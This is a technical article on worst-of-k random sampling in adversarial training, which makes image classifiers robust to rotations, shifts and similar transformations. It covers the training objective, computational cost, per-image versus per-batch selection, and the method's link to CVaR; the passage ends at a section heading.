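# Worst-of-k random sampling in adversarial training against image transformations

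## The problem worst-of-k training answers

Worst-of-k training trains an image classifier to keep giving the right answer when the image changes in a simple way, such as a small rotation, a shift of a few pixels, a different hue, or a layer of fog. At each training step, the program draws k random settings of the change for every image, runs the classifier on all k altered versions, and updates the classifier only on the version with the highest error. The method is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs it handles badly. It substitutes for finding the worst possible setting and takes less computation.

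Worst-of-k training addresses the weakness that image classifiers can fail on pictures that have only been rotated and shifted. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues documented this in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017) on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image width. People still recognise such pictures easily, but a CIFAR-10 classifier that got about 93% of unaltered test images right got fewer than 10% right when the researchers picked the worst allowed rotation and shift for each image. A crooked camera might cause such errors without anyone tampering with individual pixels.

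Those classifiers were convolutional networks, the dominant design of the time. Researchers are still studying the problem in vision transformers, a newer design. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests several vision transformers against worst-case shifts, both shifts that push part of the scene out of view and shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Its modified transformer is more robust to these shifts than the ordinary ones.

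### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w to make its average loss small. The loss L(x, y; w) measures how badly the network does on an image x with correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3.

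Robust training puts the highest loss within reach in place of the loss on the image as it stands:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(T(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\Big]$$

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog. Here x is the grid of pixel values and y is the label "dog". The transformation parameters δ are three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts, s<sub>u</sub> and s<sub>v</sub>. The set Δ holds every allowed triple: angles from −30 to 30 degrees, and shifts from −3 to 3 pixels in each direction. T(x, δ) is the picture that results from turning the photograph by θ about its centre and then shifting it. A pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

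$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + s_u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + s_v .$$

Rotating an image by 30 degrees and shifting it by (3, −2) moves the pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 3). This position falls between two pixels, so the software blends neighbouring values. It also fills the empty corners with black.

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over images. Inside it, the max finds the angle and shifts at which the current network has its highest loss on each image. This search is the inner maximization. The outer min finds weights that make these highest losses small on average. The worst δ differs between images and changes with the weights, so the program has to search again at every step.

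The worst-case loss can be much higher than the average. Suppose the network has a loss of 0.1 on the dog at nearly every setting, but a loss of 4 in a narrow region that takes up 1% of Δ. The maximum loss is then 4, but the average over all settings is about 0.14, so training on the average does little to reduce the loss in that region.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, wrote the objective in this general form (with G where the formula above has T), which covers rotations, changes of background colour and snowfall. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, worked with the version for rotations and shifts. The search measures the 30 degrees from the original photograph, which may already be tilted by an unknown amount. A dog that leans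 by 20 degrees can end up 50 degrees from upright. Because the search may therefore go beyond the versions that occur in the data, Yang and colleagues treat the loss it yields as an upper bound on the one they want to reduce.

### Why the worst setting is hard to find

Gradient ascent is the obvious method for the inner maximization, but when Engstrom and colleagues tested it, it found far fewer errors than exhaustive search did on the same networks. It starts at a random angle and shift, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving back inside Δ whenever a step leaves it. On rotation and shift parameters this is called spatial PGD, for projected gradient descent, the usual name even when the procedure maximizes the loss. The test used 200 steps per image, each 1% of the parameter range.

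Their plots of the loss largely explain this. Over the plane of rotations and left-right shifts, the loss on a single image has many separate peaks, a good number of them low, with flat stretches between. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest peak and stays there, however low it is. On the flat stretches, the gradient is close to zero and gives almost no direction to follow. The researchers also took 50 random images and marked every angle at which the network misclassified each one. These angles form scattered intervals with correct answers in between, so a network might misclassify an image at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

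Trying only the largest allowed rotations and shifts, instead of searching, would be a decent guess but would miss some failures. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a shorter workshop paper from the same project by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, gives some evidence for this. It reports which settings an exhaustive search chose against a network trained on random rotations and shifts, in an attack that also changed each pixel slightly. For most images, the search chose settings at the ends of the range, but for some it did not.

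The better-known branch of adversarial training deals instead with small changes to individual pixels. The transformation is addition, T(x, δ) = x + δ, and Δ contains every δ whose size, by some measure, stays under a small bound ε. Robey and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the general objective. The search space is enormous, since δ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, or 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but gradient ascent does well in it. Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier work by Aleksander Madry's group in which gradient ascent reliably found pixel changes close to the worst possible.

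Engstrom and colleagues conjecture that gradient ascent struggles to find the worst rotation and shift because the search has only three dimensions. A plausible reading is that among the 3,072 dimensions of a pixel perturbation, it can usually find a direction that increases the loss, while among three it often cannot. A pixel perturbation also stays very near the original image, whereas rotating a photo of a dog by 30 degrees changes most pixel values a lot, even though a person sees the same dog. Training against pixel perturbations does not help with rotations and shifts either, since networks trained this way still failed on almost every MNIST digit under the worst combination of the two.

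Δ has only three dimensions, so a computer can search it with a fixed grid, computing the loss at every point. The grid in the longer 2017 paper has seven horizontal shifts, seven vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 1,519 versions of each image. A coarser grid with five shifts in each direction and the same 31 angles makes 775. Neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart, so grid search can still miss a very narrow peak in the loss, but it cannot get stuck on a low one. Grid search is infeasible for pixel changes because even two candidate values per entry would give 2<sup>3072</sup> combinations.

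Grid search is practical for testing a finished network, which happens once. In training, the program would have to run the network on hundreds of versions of every image at every step, multiplying training time by roughly the number of grid points. That number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Robey and colleagues used weather and lighting transformations with eight parameters, and a grid with ten values per parameter would have a hundred million points.

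### Between one draw and all of them

Random augmentation, a standard practice that long predates this line of research, requires the least computation. The program draws one δ at random for each image and trains on the result. This adds no runs of the network, but it minimizes the average loss over Δ, which may reveal little about the worst case, as the example of the dog showed.

Worst-of-k training makes k independent draws and keeps the one with the highest loss:

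$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le k} L\big(T(x,\delta_i),\,y;\,w\big)\Big]$$

With k = 1, the method is random augmentation. As k grows, the highest loss among the draws approaches the true maximum over Δ, and the method approaches an exhaustive search. For any finite k, the highest sampled loss cannot exceed that maximum and usually falls below it, so the network trains on versions that are hard but usually not the hardest.

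The shape of the loss affects this search less than it affects gradient ascent. Each draw is independent of the previous ones, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum or in a region where the loss is flat. It also doesn't need the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, so T can be any operation one can sample from, including a choice from a list.

Training on the worst of k random versions changes the training goal, while averaging the loss over the same k versions only makes each update less noisy. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) explains that the average has the same expected value as the loss on a single random version.

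Worst-of-k sampling can also be used to test a trained network. In this attack, a tester draws k random settings for each image and counts the image as a failure if the network gets any of the k versions wrong. Yang and colleagues separate the search used in training (the defense) from the search used in testing (the attack), because the training search has to use little compute, while the test search can be thorough. A network that withstands ten random draws may still fail somewhere on a grid of 775 points, so grid accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point of the grid, is the stricter measure.

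### Where the method came from, and its other names

The 2017 workshop paper includes gradient ascent, grid search and random augmentation, but not worst-of-k, which appears as an attack in the longer version of December 2017. Engstrom and colleagues had counted how many grid points fool each network. Most did not, but for many images a sizeable fraction did, so a few random draws should include one that fools the network, and on the networks they tested they often did. By the time of the conference version, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019), they had turned the attack into a training method with k = 10.

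Two groups published nearly the same rule in 2020 under other names. MaxUp, from February of that year, trains on the worst of m random versions of each image, where m corresponds to k. Gong and colleagues call it a "lightweight" form of adversarial training, but their goal was higher accuracy on unaltered images, with robustness as a by-product. Their ImageNet experiments used four versions per image and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another, so good results there are weak evidence of robustness to worst-case rotations.

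Model-based Robust Training, or MRT-k, followed in May. Robey and colleagues did aim at robustness, mostly to changes such as snow, fog and brightness, for which no formula exists, so a second neural network has to learn T from examples. Their text describes choosing the worst draw for each image, but their pseudocode draws a setting for each image in a batch, adds up the losses, repeats this k times and keeps the round with the highest total. Harder and easier draws largely cancel in the total, so in a large batch the chosen round is only a little harder than a typical one. At equal k, the pseudocode therefore describes a weaker search than choosing the worst of k draws separately for each image. It also adds a loss on the unaltered images, with an adjustable weight. Chapter 4 of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), returns to the framework.

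Researchers have since applied the rule beyond ordinary classification. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) applies it to networks trained to learn new tasks from a few examples, and selects the hardest of m altered tasks. *Beyond Random Augmentations* (2023) uses it in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by comparing two altered views of the same picture. The method makes N views, computes the loss for every pair (six pairs when N is 4) and trains on the pair with the highest loss.

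*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) objects that any selection by loss reduces variety. It measures variety by the entropy of the distribution over transformations, which is highest when all of them are equally likely, as under random augmentation, so a rule that prefers high losses must lower it. This is correct, but worst-of-k training can lower it only by a limited amount. If there are n equally likely transformations, each can be selected only if it is among the k draws, which has a probability of at most k/n. No transformation can therefore become more than k times as frequent as under random augmentation, and the entropy cannot fall by more than log k. With 775 settings and k = 10, it falls from about 6.7 to no less than 4.3 (in natural logarithms), the entropy of a uniform choice among about 77 settings.

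## One training step and what it costs

Each step of worst-of-k training consists of a search and an ordinary update. For CIFAR-10 with rotations and shifts, a step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of B training images with their labels.
2. For each image, draw k settings δ<sub>1</sub>, …, δ<sub>k</sub> independently from Δ, the set of allowed angles and shifts.
3. Apply each setting to its image, which gives kB altered images.
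4. Run the network on all of them with the current weights and record a separate loss for each. This needs forward passes only.
5. For each original image, keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other k − 1.
6. Run the network again on the B versions kept, average their losses, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

Yang and colleagues used B = 64. MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, the published code for Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, defaults to 128. B is the number of original images, so the update in step 6 uses as many images as ordinary training does, whatever k is. Both groups trained for 80,000 steps. With 64 images per step, each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is used about 102 times. With k = 10, that gives each image about 1,000 draws over the whole run, but only ten are tested against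 the same set of weights.

Step 6 ignores the versions that lost, although the objective contains a maximum over all k. Gong and colleagues give the reason:

$$\nabla_w \max_{1\le i\le k} L\big(T(x,\delta_i),y;w\big) \;=\; \nabla_w L\big(T(x,\delta_{i^*}),y;w\big),$$

where i* is the draw with the highest loss. A very small change in the weights leaves the same draw on top, unless two are tied, so it affects the maximum only through that draw. The other k − 1 versions need no backward pass, and most of the method's economy comes from this.

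### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The image is the photograph of a dog, k is 10, and the table shows angles and shifts rounded to whole numbers.

| Draw | Angle | Shifts | Probability of "dog" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4° | (1, −2) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −17° | (0, 2) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 26° | (−3, 1) | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 4 | −8° | (2, 0) | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 12° | (−1, −1) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
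| 6 | −29° | (2, 3) | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 21° | (−2, −3) | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| 8 | 1° | (3, 1) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 9 | −22° | (−1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 15° | (0, −2) | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The program keeps draw 7. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The derivative is −0.91 at draw 7 and −0.05 at draw 1, so the update pushes the score for "dog" up about 18 times as hard as draw 1 would have. Suppose the network then gives "dog" a probability of 0.12 on this version. The loss has fallen from 2.41 to 2.12, but the network still gets the picture wrong, and correcting it takes many such steps.

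Random augmentation would have trained on a single draw, and seven of the ten have a loss of 0.30 or less, so the correction would probably have been small. Training on the average over all ten versions would include draw 7, but with a tenth of the weight. The program keeps no record of the search, and it draws ten new settings when the dog comes up again about 780 steps later.

Some rules fall between the average and the maximum. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021) proposes one that trains on all the altered versions and gives more weight to those with a higher loss, with a penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ), the best weights are proportional to exp(L<sub>i</sub>/λ). With λ = 1, draw 7 gets 46% of the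 weight in the example and draw 3 gets 14%. The rule approaches worst-of-k as λ shrinks towards zero and the plain average as λ grows. A weighted sum needs a backward pass for every version, so it takes more compute than keeping only the worst.

### Selection per image and selection per batch

Step 5 compares the versions of each image with each other. This is easy to get wrong because the usual loss functions in deep-learning software return the average over a batch unless the user asks for separate values. If a program draws one setting per image, computes the batch's average loss, repeats this k times and keeps the round with the highest average, it selects one round for the whole batch instead of the worst version of each image.

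Suppose image A has losses of 0.1 and 3.0 in two rounds, and image B has losses of 2.5 and 0.2. The losses total 2.6 in the first round and 3.2 in the second, so the program keeps the second round and trains on losses of 3.0 and 0.2. Choosing the highest loss for each image would have kept 3.0 and 2.5.

The loss of hard versions grows with the batch. Assume that the losses of an image over random settings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently for each image. The highest of ten independent normal values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selection per image trains on an expected loss of μ + 1.54σ. The total over B images has mean Bμ and standard deviation σ√B. The highest of ten such totals is on average Bμ + 1.54σ√B, and dividing by B gives the expected loss per image:

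$$\mu + \frac{1.54\,\sigma}{\sqrt{B}} .$$

For a batch of 64, the gain is 0.19σ, an eighth of the 1.54σ that selection per image gains with the same ten forward passes. Selection per image with two draws gains 0.56σ, nearly three times as much as the batch. Extra rounds hardly help, since a batch of 64 would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> rounds to reach 1.54σ per image.

Real losses are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. This changes the figures but barely affects the conclusion. If one image has a loss of 8 in some round while the others stay near 0.1, that image determines which round is selected, and the other 63 get effectively random settings. The calculation also assumes a separate setting for each image. A program that applies one rotation to the whole batch would lose less, because an angle that is hard for one image is often hard for others, but it could not give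 each image its own worst angle.

This difference affects how to interpret the results of Robey and colleagues, because their pseudocode keeps whole rounds but their text does not. The only way to tell which rule produced their reported accuracies is to check their released code. If they used the rule in the pseudocode, their MRT-10 was closer to random augmentation than to Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 training.

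Recent work on choosing augmentations selects them separately for each image. *ActiveAugment* (August 2026) scores every candidate version of an image under the current model and keeps the one with the highest score. Besides the classification loss, the score includes the distance between the network's internal representations of the original and altered images, which can be large even when the network still classifies the altered image correctly.

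### Range and distribution of the draws

Engstrom and colleagues draw uniformly from the range that the later grid attack covers. This is a sensible default when the aim is robustness over that range, although they also trained with a wider one. The result of uniform sampling depends on how the transformation is parameterized. For rotations, every angle is equally likely. Robey and colleagues draw uniformly from an eight-dimensional cube, and a neural network turns its points into snow or fog. Equal volumes of the cube need not correspond to equal amounts of snow.

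When Δ is a list of kinds of change, random draws can leave some out. With ten kinds and ten draws, any given kind is missing from an image's candidates 35% of the time. *ActiveAugment* avoids this by picking a strength at random (low, medium or high) and then trying every kind of change at that strength.

The range must exclude settings that destroy the label, because selecting by loss makes them more harmful. Suppose 1% of the settings push the dog out of the frame. Random augmentation then trains on an empty picture labelled "dog" 1% of the time. Worst-of-10 draws at least one such setting about 10% of the time, and it will often train on the empty picture because that picture has the highest loss.

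Yang and colleagues and MadryLab both drop the usual random shifts from data augmentation, since the search already covers shifts, and keep only random left-right flips. It seems best to flip an image once, before the search, because a new flip for every candidate would make the flip one more parameter to search over.

### Filling the borders

Rotating a square image by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty, and shifting it can increase the empty area. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled this area with black, but in a smaller experiment they filled it by reflecting the image at its edge. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with random augmentation using each kind of fill and tested them with both.

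| Borders in training | Grid accuracy with black borders | Grid accuracy with mirrored borders |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Either, chosen at random for each image | 56.95% | 52.60% |

The network trained only with black borders lost 19 points when the filler changed, although the angles and shifts were the same. It had evidently become more robust to rotated pictures with black corners than to rotation itself. A second training range showed a similar drop, from 62.42% to 42.37%. Training used one random draw per image, so the size of the gap may differ under worst-of-10 training. The search would not remove the gap, however, because every candidate has the same kind of border.

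The network trained with both fillers scored about 3 points lower under black borders and 1 point lower under mirrored ones than the network trained for each. That is a small loss when nobody knows what the borders will look like in use. In a photograph from a tilted camera, the corners show more of the real scene. A program can imitate this with a large photograph by rotating it and then cropping, but a CIFAR-10 image has no spare margin.

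Engstrom and colleagues also tested a "black canvas", a black background large enough that rotating the image cuts nothing off. MadryLab's code makes the canvas 64 by 64 pixels for CIFAR-10. Grid accuracy after random augmentation was 63.64% on the canvas and 58.90% with cropping, so lost image content explains only a small part of the failures. The canvas has four times as many pixels as the original image, so a convolutional network needs roughly four times the computation to process it.

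### The unaltered image as a candidate

Worst-of-k training as described above almost never shows the network an unaltered image, because a uniform draw is very unlikely to set the angle and both shifts to exactly zero. Adding the original as candidate k + 1 takes one more forward pass and means the network trains on it whenever it is the hardest version.

There is some reason to include the original image among the candidates. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained with worst-of-10 classified 92.35% of randomly rotated and shifted test images correctly but only 91.34% of unaltered ones, so images without the black corners left by rotation had become slightly harder for it. However, one extra candidate probably has a small effect, since an original exactly as hard as a typical random version would be selected only about one time in eleven. Adding a separate loss term for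 the original, as in Robey and colleagues' algorithm, or training on both the original and the selected version, as in *ActiveAugment*, ensures that the original is used in every update.

When a neural network has learned the transformation, δ = 0 may still change the image. The pseudocode of Robey and colleagues starts the search with a vector of zeros, but only as a placeholder that the first round of draws replaces.

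### Batch normalization during the search

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a mean from the values passing through them and divide by a standard deviation. In training mode, a layer computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch and updates running averages of them. In evaluation mode, it uses the running averages without updating them.

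If the search runs in training mode, batch normalization makes a candidate's loss depend on the other images in its batch. Its running averages also include all k candidates per image, most of which the network never trains on. In evaluation mode, a candidate's loss depends only on the candidate and the network, so the ranking is less noisy. Evaluation mode also turns off dropout, which randomly disables units during training and could cause a candidate to be selected because of which units were disabled.

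The running averages used in evaluation mode lag behind the weights, especially early in training, so the version that ranks highest in the search may not have the highest loss in step 6. Evaluation mode still seems the better default for the search, with the model switched back to training mode for the update. MadryLab's instructions do not specify the mode, so it is worth checking when comparing implementations. Gong and colleagues held the batch-normalization parameters fixed when they fine-tuned EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers.

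### Warming up with ordinary augmentation

When training from scratch, Gong and colleagues use ordinary augmentation for the first five epochs (passes through the training set), then switch to the worst of m versions of each image. A likely reason is that an untrained network gives the ten classes of CIFAR-10 about equal probability, so every version has a loss near 2.3 and the ranking is mostly noise. In a run of 200 epochs with ten draws, the five ordinary epochs reduce the computation by only about 2%. Engstrom and colleagues describe no such phase and use ten draws every time an image comes up.

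### Counting the passes

The cost of a step is easiest to count in forward passes per image. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, because at each layer the program computes one gradient for the layer's inputs and another for its weights. An ordinary training step therefore costs 3 units. Worst-of-k adds k units for the search, so its cost relative to ordinary training is

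$$\frac{k+3}{3} = 1 + \frac{k}{3}.$$

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Units | Relative to an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst-of-4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Worst-of-10 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Worst-of-20 | 21 | 1 | 23 | 7.7 |
| Average over 10 versions | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Grid of 775 points | 776 | 1 | 778 | 259 |

A ten-hour training run would take about 43 hours with worst-of-10 and 108 days with the grid. Averaging over ten versions takes more than twice the computation of worst-of-10, because every version needs a backward pass.

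Engstrom and colleagues report that worst-of-10 multiplies training time by roughly six. They count ten forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in standard training. If a backward pass took as long as a forward pass, the ratio would be 11 to 2, or 5.5. Counting the backward pass as two units makes it 12 to 3, or 4. The 12 is one unit below the 13 in the table because their count does not repeat the forward pass for the winning version.

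Gong and colleagues describe the extra time as slight. This is hard to reconcile with their own count of m additional forward passes, which with their usual m = 4 makes a step take 2.3 times as much computation. The absolute amount of computation was still modest in their ImageNet experiments, because they fine-tuned pretrained networks for only 5 or 20 epochs.

These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, and actual running times can be higher or lower than they suggest. For example, a small network may leave much of a graphics processor idle at a batch size of 64, so processing ten times as many images may take less than ten times as long.

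### Memory

Gong and colleagues are right that the search adds little to memory use. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, which usually take up far more memory during training than the images do. The search needs no backward pass, so the program can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them.

An implementation can avoid repeating the forward pass by storing the intermediate results for all k versions of each image and running the backward pass only through the version with the highest loss. For worst-of-10, this reduces computation from 13 units to 12 but increases the memory for intermediate results about tenfold, which is usually not worthwhile. It also forces the search and the update to use the same batch-normalization mode.

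The altered images take up little memory for CIFAR-10, about 8 megabytes for 64 images with ten draws each, stored as 32-bit numbers. With the same number of draws, 256 ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels take up 1.5 gigabytes. The program can avoid storing all the altered images at once by processing one draw per image at a time. For each image, it stores the highest loss so far and the δ that produced it, then regenerates the version with the highest loss at the end. Memory use then hardly depends on k. The loop resembles the one Robey and colleagues printed, except that it compares losses separately for each image.

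### Generating the altered images

The count of passes leaves out the work of transforming the images. Rotating and shifting a 32-by-32 image takes a few simple operations per pixel, which is negligible next to a pass through the network if the graphics processor does both. But often the main processor prepares the images for it. With k = 10, the main processor has ten times as many images to prepare, and the graphics processor may have to wait for them. This wait may partly explain why Yang and colleagues needed about three times more training time when they raised k from 10 to 20, although the count of passes predicts 1.8 times.

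Koçyiğit, Hospedales and Bilen (2022), in *Accelerating Self-Supervised Learning via Efficient Training Strategies*, met the same bottleneck. Loading images and making several versions of each could hold up a fast graphics card, so they moved this work onto the card with Nvidia's DALI library. They found this important for turning a reduction in computation into shorter training time.

Learned transformations take more computation because every draw needs a pass through the network that generates the snow or fog. If a generator pass takes g units, worst-of-k takes about k(1 + g) + 3. With k = 10, that is 23 units for g = 1 and 63 for g = 5, compared with 13 without a generator. The generators of Robey and colleagues encode an image's content and then decode it together with a chosen δ, so a program could encode each image once and repeat only the decoding for the k draws.

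### Cheaper selection

The search only has to rank the versions of an image by loss, so fairly inaccurate loss estimates may be good enough. Koçyiğit and colleagues relied on this in self-supervised learning, where their method trains on the pair of views with the highest loss. They shrink the candidates to 64 by 64 pixels for the search, then train on the selected pair at the full 224 by 224. A forward pass at the lower resolution takes about (64/224)², or 8%, of the computation of a full one. They report an overhead of 5.4% of a training step for four views and 10.9% for eight. These percentages exactly match their formula for the amount of arithmetic, so they were probably calculated rather than timed.

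The same reduction would bring the search for worst-of-10 on ImageNet from 10 units to 0.8, and the whole step to about 1.3 times the compute of an ordinary training step. It is unclear how well the ranking from small images would hold for rotations and shifts. In one comparison on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with candidates at 96 pixels, Koçyiğit and colleagues got 89.7% accuracy when they selected the hardest pair and 88.4% when they selected at random, so the small images carried useful information about difficulty. However, their views differed in cropping and colour, and they measured accuracy, not robustness. The failures that Engstrom and colleagues plotted often occupy narrow ranges of angles, and a model might fail at different angles on a shrunken image than on the full one. There is less to gain on CIFAR-10, because halving the resolution leaves only 16 by 16 pixels and still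 takes a quarter of the compute of a full pass.

Searching on fewer images would also reduce computation. *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling* (2018) trains a model once on the original data and then augments only some of the images, favoring those with high loss or high influence (an estimate of how much a training image affects the model). For rotations on three datasets, augmenting 5 to 10% of the images this way gave the same accuracy as augmenting all of them, while choosing images at random required 90 to 100%. If the same held for worst-of-10 and the program searched on a tenth of the images, a step would take 4 units on average, or 1.3 times the ordinary amount. Training the first model takes one more ordinary run, which brings the total to about 2.3 ordinary runs. However, the paper tested ordinary augmentation, and a model can misclassify a rotated image even when its loss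 on the original is low, so loss on the original data might be a poor guide to which images need a search.

Choosing the hard versions once, before training, and storing them would take even less computation. *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact* (2023) tried this for ImageNet, with rules that picked stored versions by a model's confidence, entropy or loss. Random versions gave the best validation accuracy overall, given a suitable set of augmentations, although transformers tended to benefit from difficult ones. These results measure accuracy on ordinary images rather than robustness, but a fixed choice is also a weaker substitute for the search because the worst transformation can change during training. After some training on the dog at 21 degrees, the network's worst angle may be −26, but the stored set would still contain only the versions chosen before training.

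## What k random draws can find

The search in a worst-of-k step succeeds only if one of the draws lands where the loss is high. Suppose the settings with the highest losses on an image make up a fraction q of Δ. A single uniform draw misses them with probability 1 − q. The draws are independent, so all k miss with probability (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>, and the chance that at least one lands in the worst fraction is

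$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-(1-q)^k .$$

| Worst fraction q | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 18% | 63% | 299 |

The last column is close to 3/q, so halving the region's size roughly doubles the number of draws needed. Going from ten draws to twenty nearly doubles the chance of hitting a 1% region, but adds only about 10 percentage points for a 20% region, which ten draws usually hit anyway. The region's shape doesn't matter, so a single block is as likely to be hit as fifty slivers of the same total volume scattered over the range of angles.

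A draw can land in the worst 10% of settings without causing a misclassification. If the network classifies an image correctly at every setting, it is also correct in the worst 10%, only with somewhat higher loss. The chance that ten draws find an error depends on the fraction of Δ where the network is wrong.

### How much of the grid fools a network

For test images that a network classified correctly when unaltered, Engstrom and colleagues counted the points on a grid of transformations that caused errors. On MNIST, about 10% of these images failed on at least a fifth of the grid. Ten random draws find an error on such an image at least 89% of the time. However, grid search found at least one failing point for about 74% of all MNIST test images, so most images with a failing point fail on less than a fifth of the grid. If an image fails at only one of 775 grid points, ten random grid points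 include it 1.3% of the time.

The average failure rate can overstate how often k random draws will find an error. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained with random augmentation misclassified 9.1% of randomly rotated and shifted test images. If every image failed at 9.1% of its settings, ten draws would find an error on 61% of them, but the worst-of-10 attack succeeded on only 20%. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of images. The network probably gets many of these wrong at almost any angle, since it also misclassified 10% of the unaltered images. On most other images, the worst of ten draws is somewhat harder, but the network still classifies it correctly.

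The search also becomes less likely to find errors as training reduces them. If the part of Δ where the model fails on the dog image shrinks from 10% to 1%, the chance of finding it in one step falls from 65% to 9.6%. The errors that last longest are therefore likely to be those the search rarely finds.

### The expected maximum

The expected loss that worst-of-k training minimizes can be calculated from the ranks of the settings. Sort all the settings for an image by loss and give each a rank u between 0 (lowest loss) and 1 (highest). Let Q(u) be the loss at rank u. The rank of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of k ranks is below u only if all k are, which has probability u<sup>k</sup>, so its density is the derivative, k·u<sup>k−1</sup>. The expected loss of the selected version is

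$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le k} L_i\Big] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\; k\,u^{k-1}\, du .$$

The expected highest loss among k random draws is an average of the loss over all transformation settings, with more weight on the harder ones. With k = 10, the worst 10% of settings get 65% of the weight, the worst 1% get 9.6%, and the easier half gets 0.1%. The weight on a group of highest-loss settings equals the probability that at least one draw lands in it, because the highest loss then comes from that group.

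Training with fresh draws at every step reduces the expected maximum loss over k draws, because the gradient of the selected loss is on average the gradient of that expected maximum. Longer training does not change this objective into the true maximum. In the earlier example, the dog has a loss of 4 on 1% of Δ and 0.1 elsewhere, so the expected maximum is 0.47 for ten draws, 0.81 for twenty and 2.57 for a hundred. A network could still fail on that 1% and have a fairly low worst-of-10 loss.

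Statisticians call the expected maximum of r draws the r-extremile. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) lists it in a family of objectives that take a weighted average of the sorted losses, where a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. The family also includes the plain average, which weights all losses equally.

### Averaging the worst tenth

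A better-known member of the family is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) recommends defining it as the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. In the dog example, the worst 10% of settings contains the bad 1% and another 9% with a loss of 0.1, so the CVaR is 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the worst-of-10 objective.

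The two are always fairly close if the tail has size 1/k. CVaR is also the highest average loss one can get by changing how often each setting occurs, provided that no setting becomes more than k times as frequent. Selecting the worst of k draws respects the same limit, so its expected loss cannot exceed the CVaR. It cannot fall far below it either. The worst 1/k of the settings carries at least 63% of the weight in the expected maximum, and within that group the higher losses get more weight. For a loss that is never negative, such as cross-entropy, this gives

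$$0.63\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/k} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le k} L_i\Big] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/k},$$

where CVaR<sub>1/k</sub> is the average over the worst 1/k of the settings. Worst-of-10 training can therefore be understood as training on roughly the worst tenth of the transformations, and worst-of-20 on roughly the worst twentieth.

Estimating the average loss over the worst tenth of transformations (the CVaR) from ten draws also gives worst-of-10, because a tenth of ten draws is one draw. The estimate is too low on average, because often none of the draws lands in the worst tenth. Mehta and colleagues analyse this bias for small batches of training examples and show that it makes ordinary stochastic gradient descent minimize a surrogate objective instead of the intended one. For CVaR over the worst tenth and batches of ten, the surrogate is the expected maximum loss. The same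 arithmetic applies to k versions of one image.

### Other objectives between the average and the worst case

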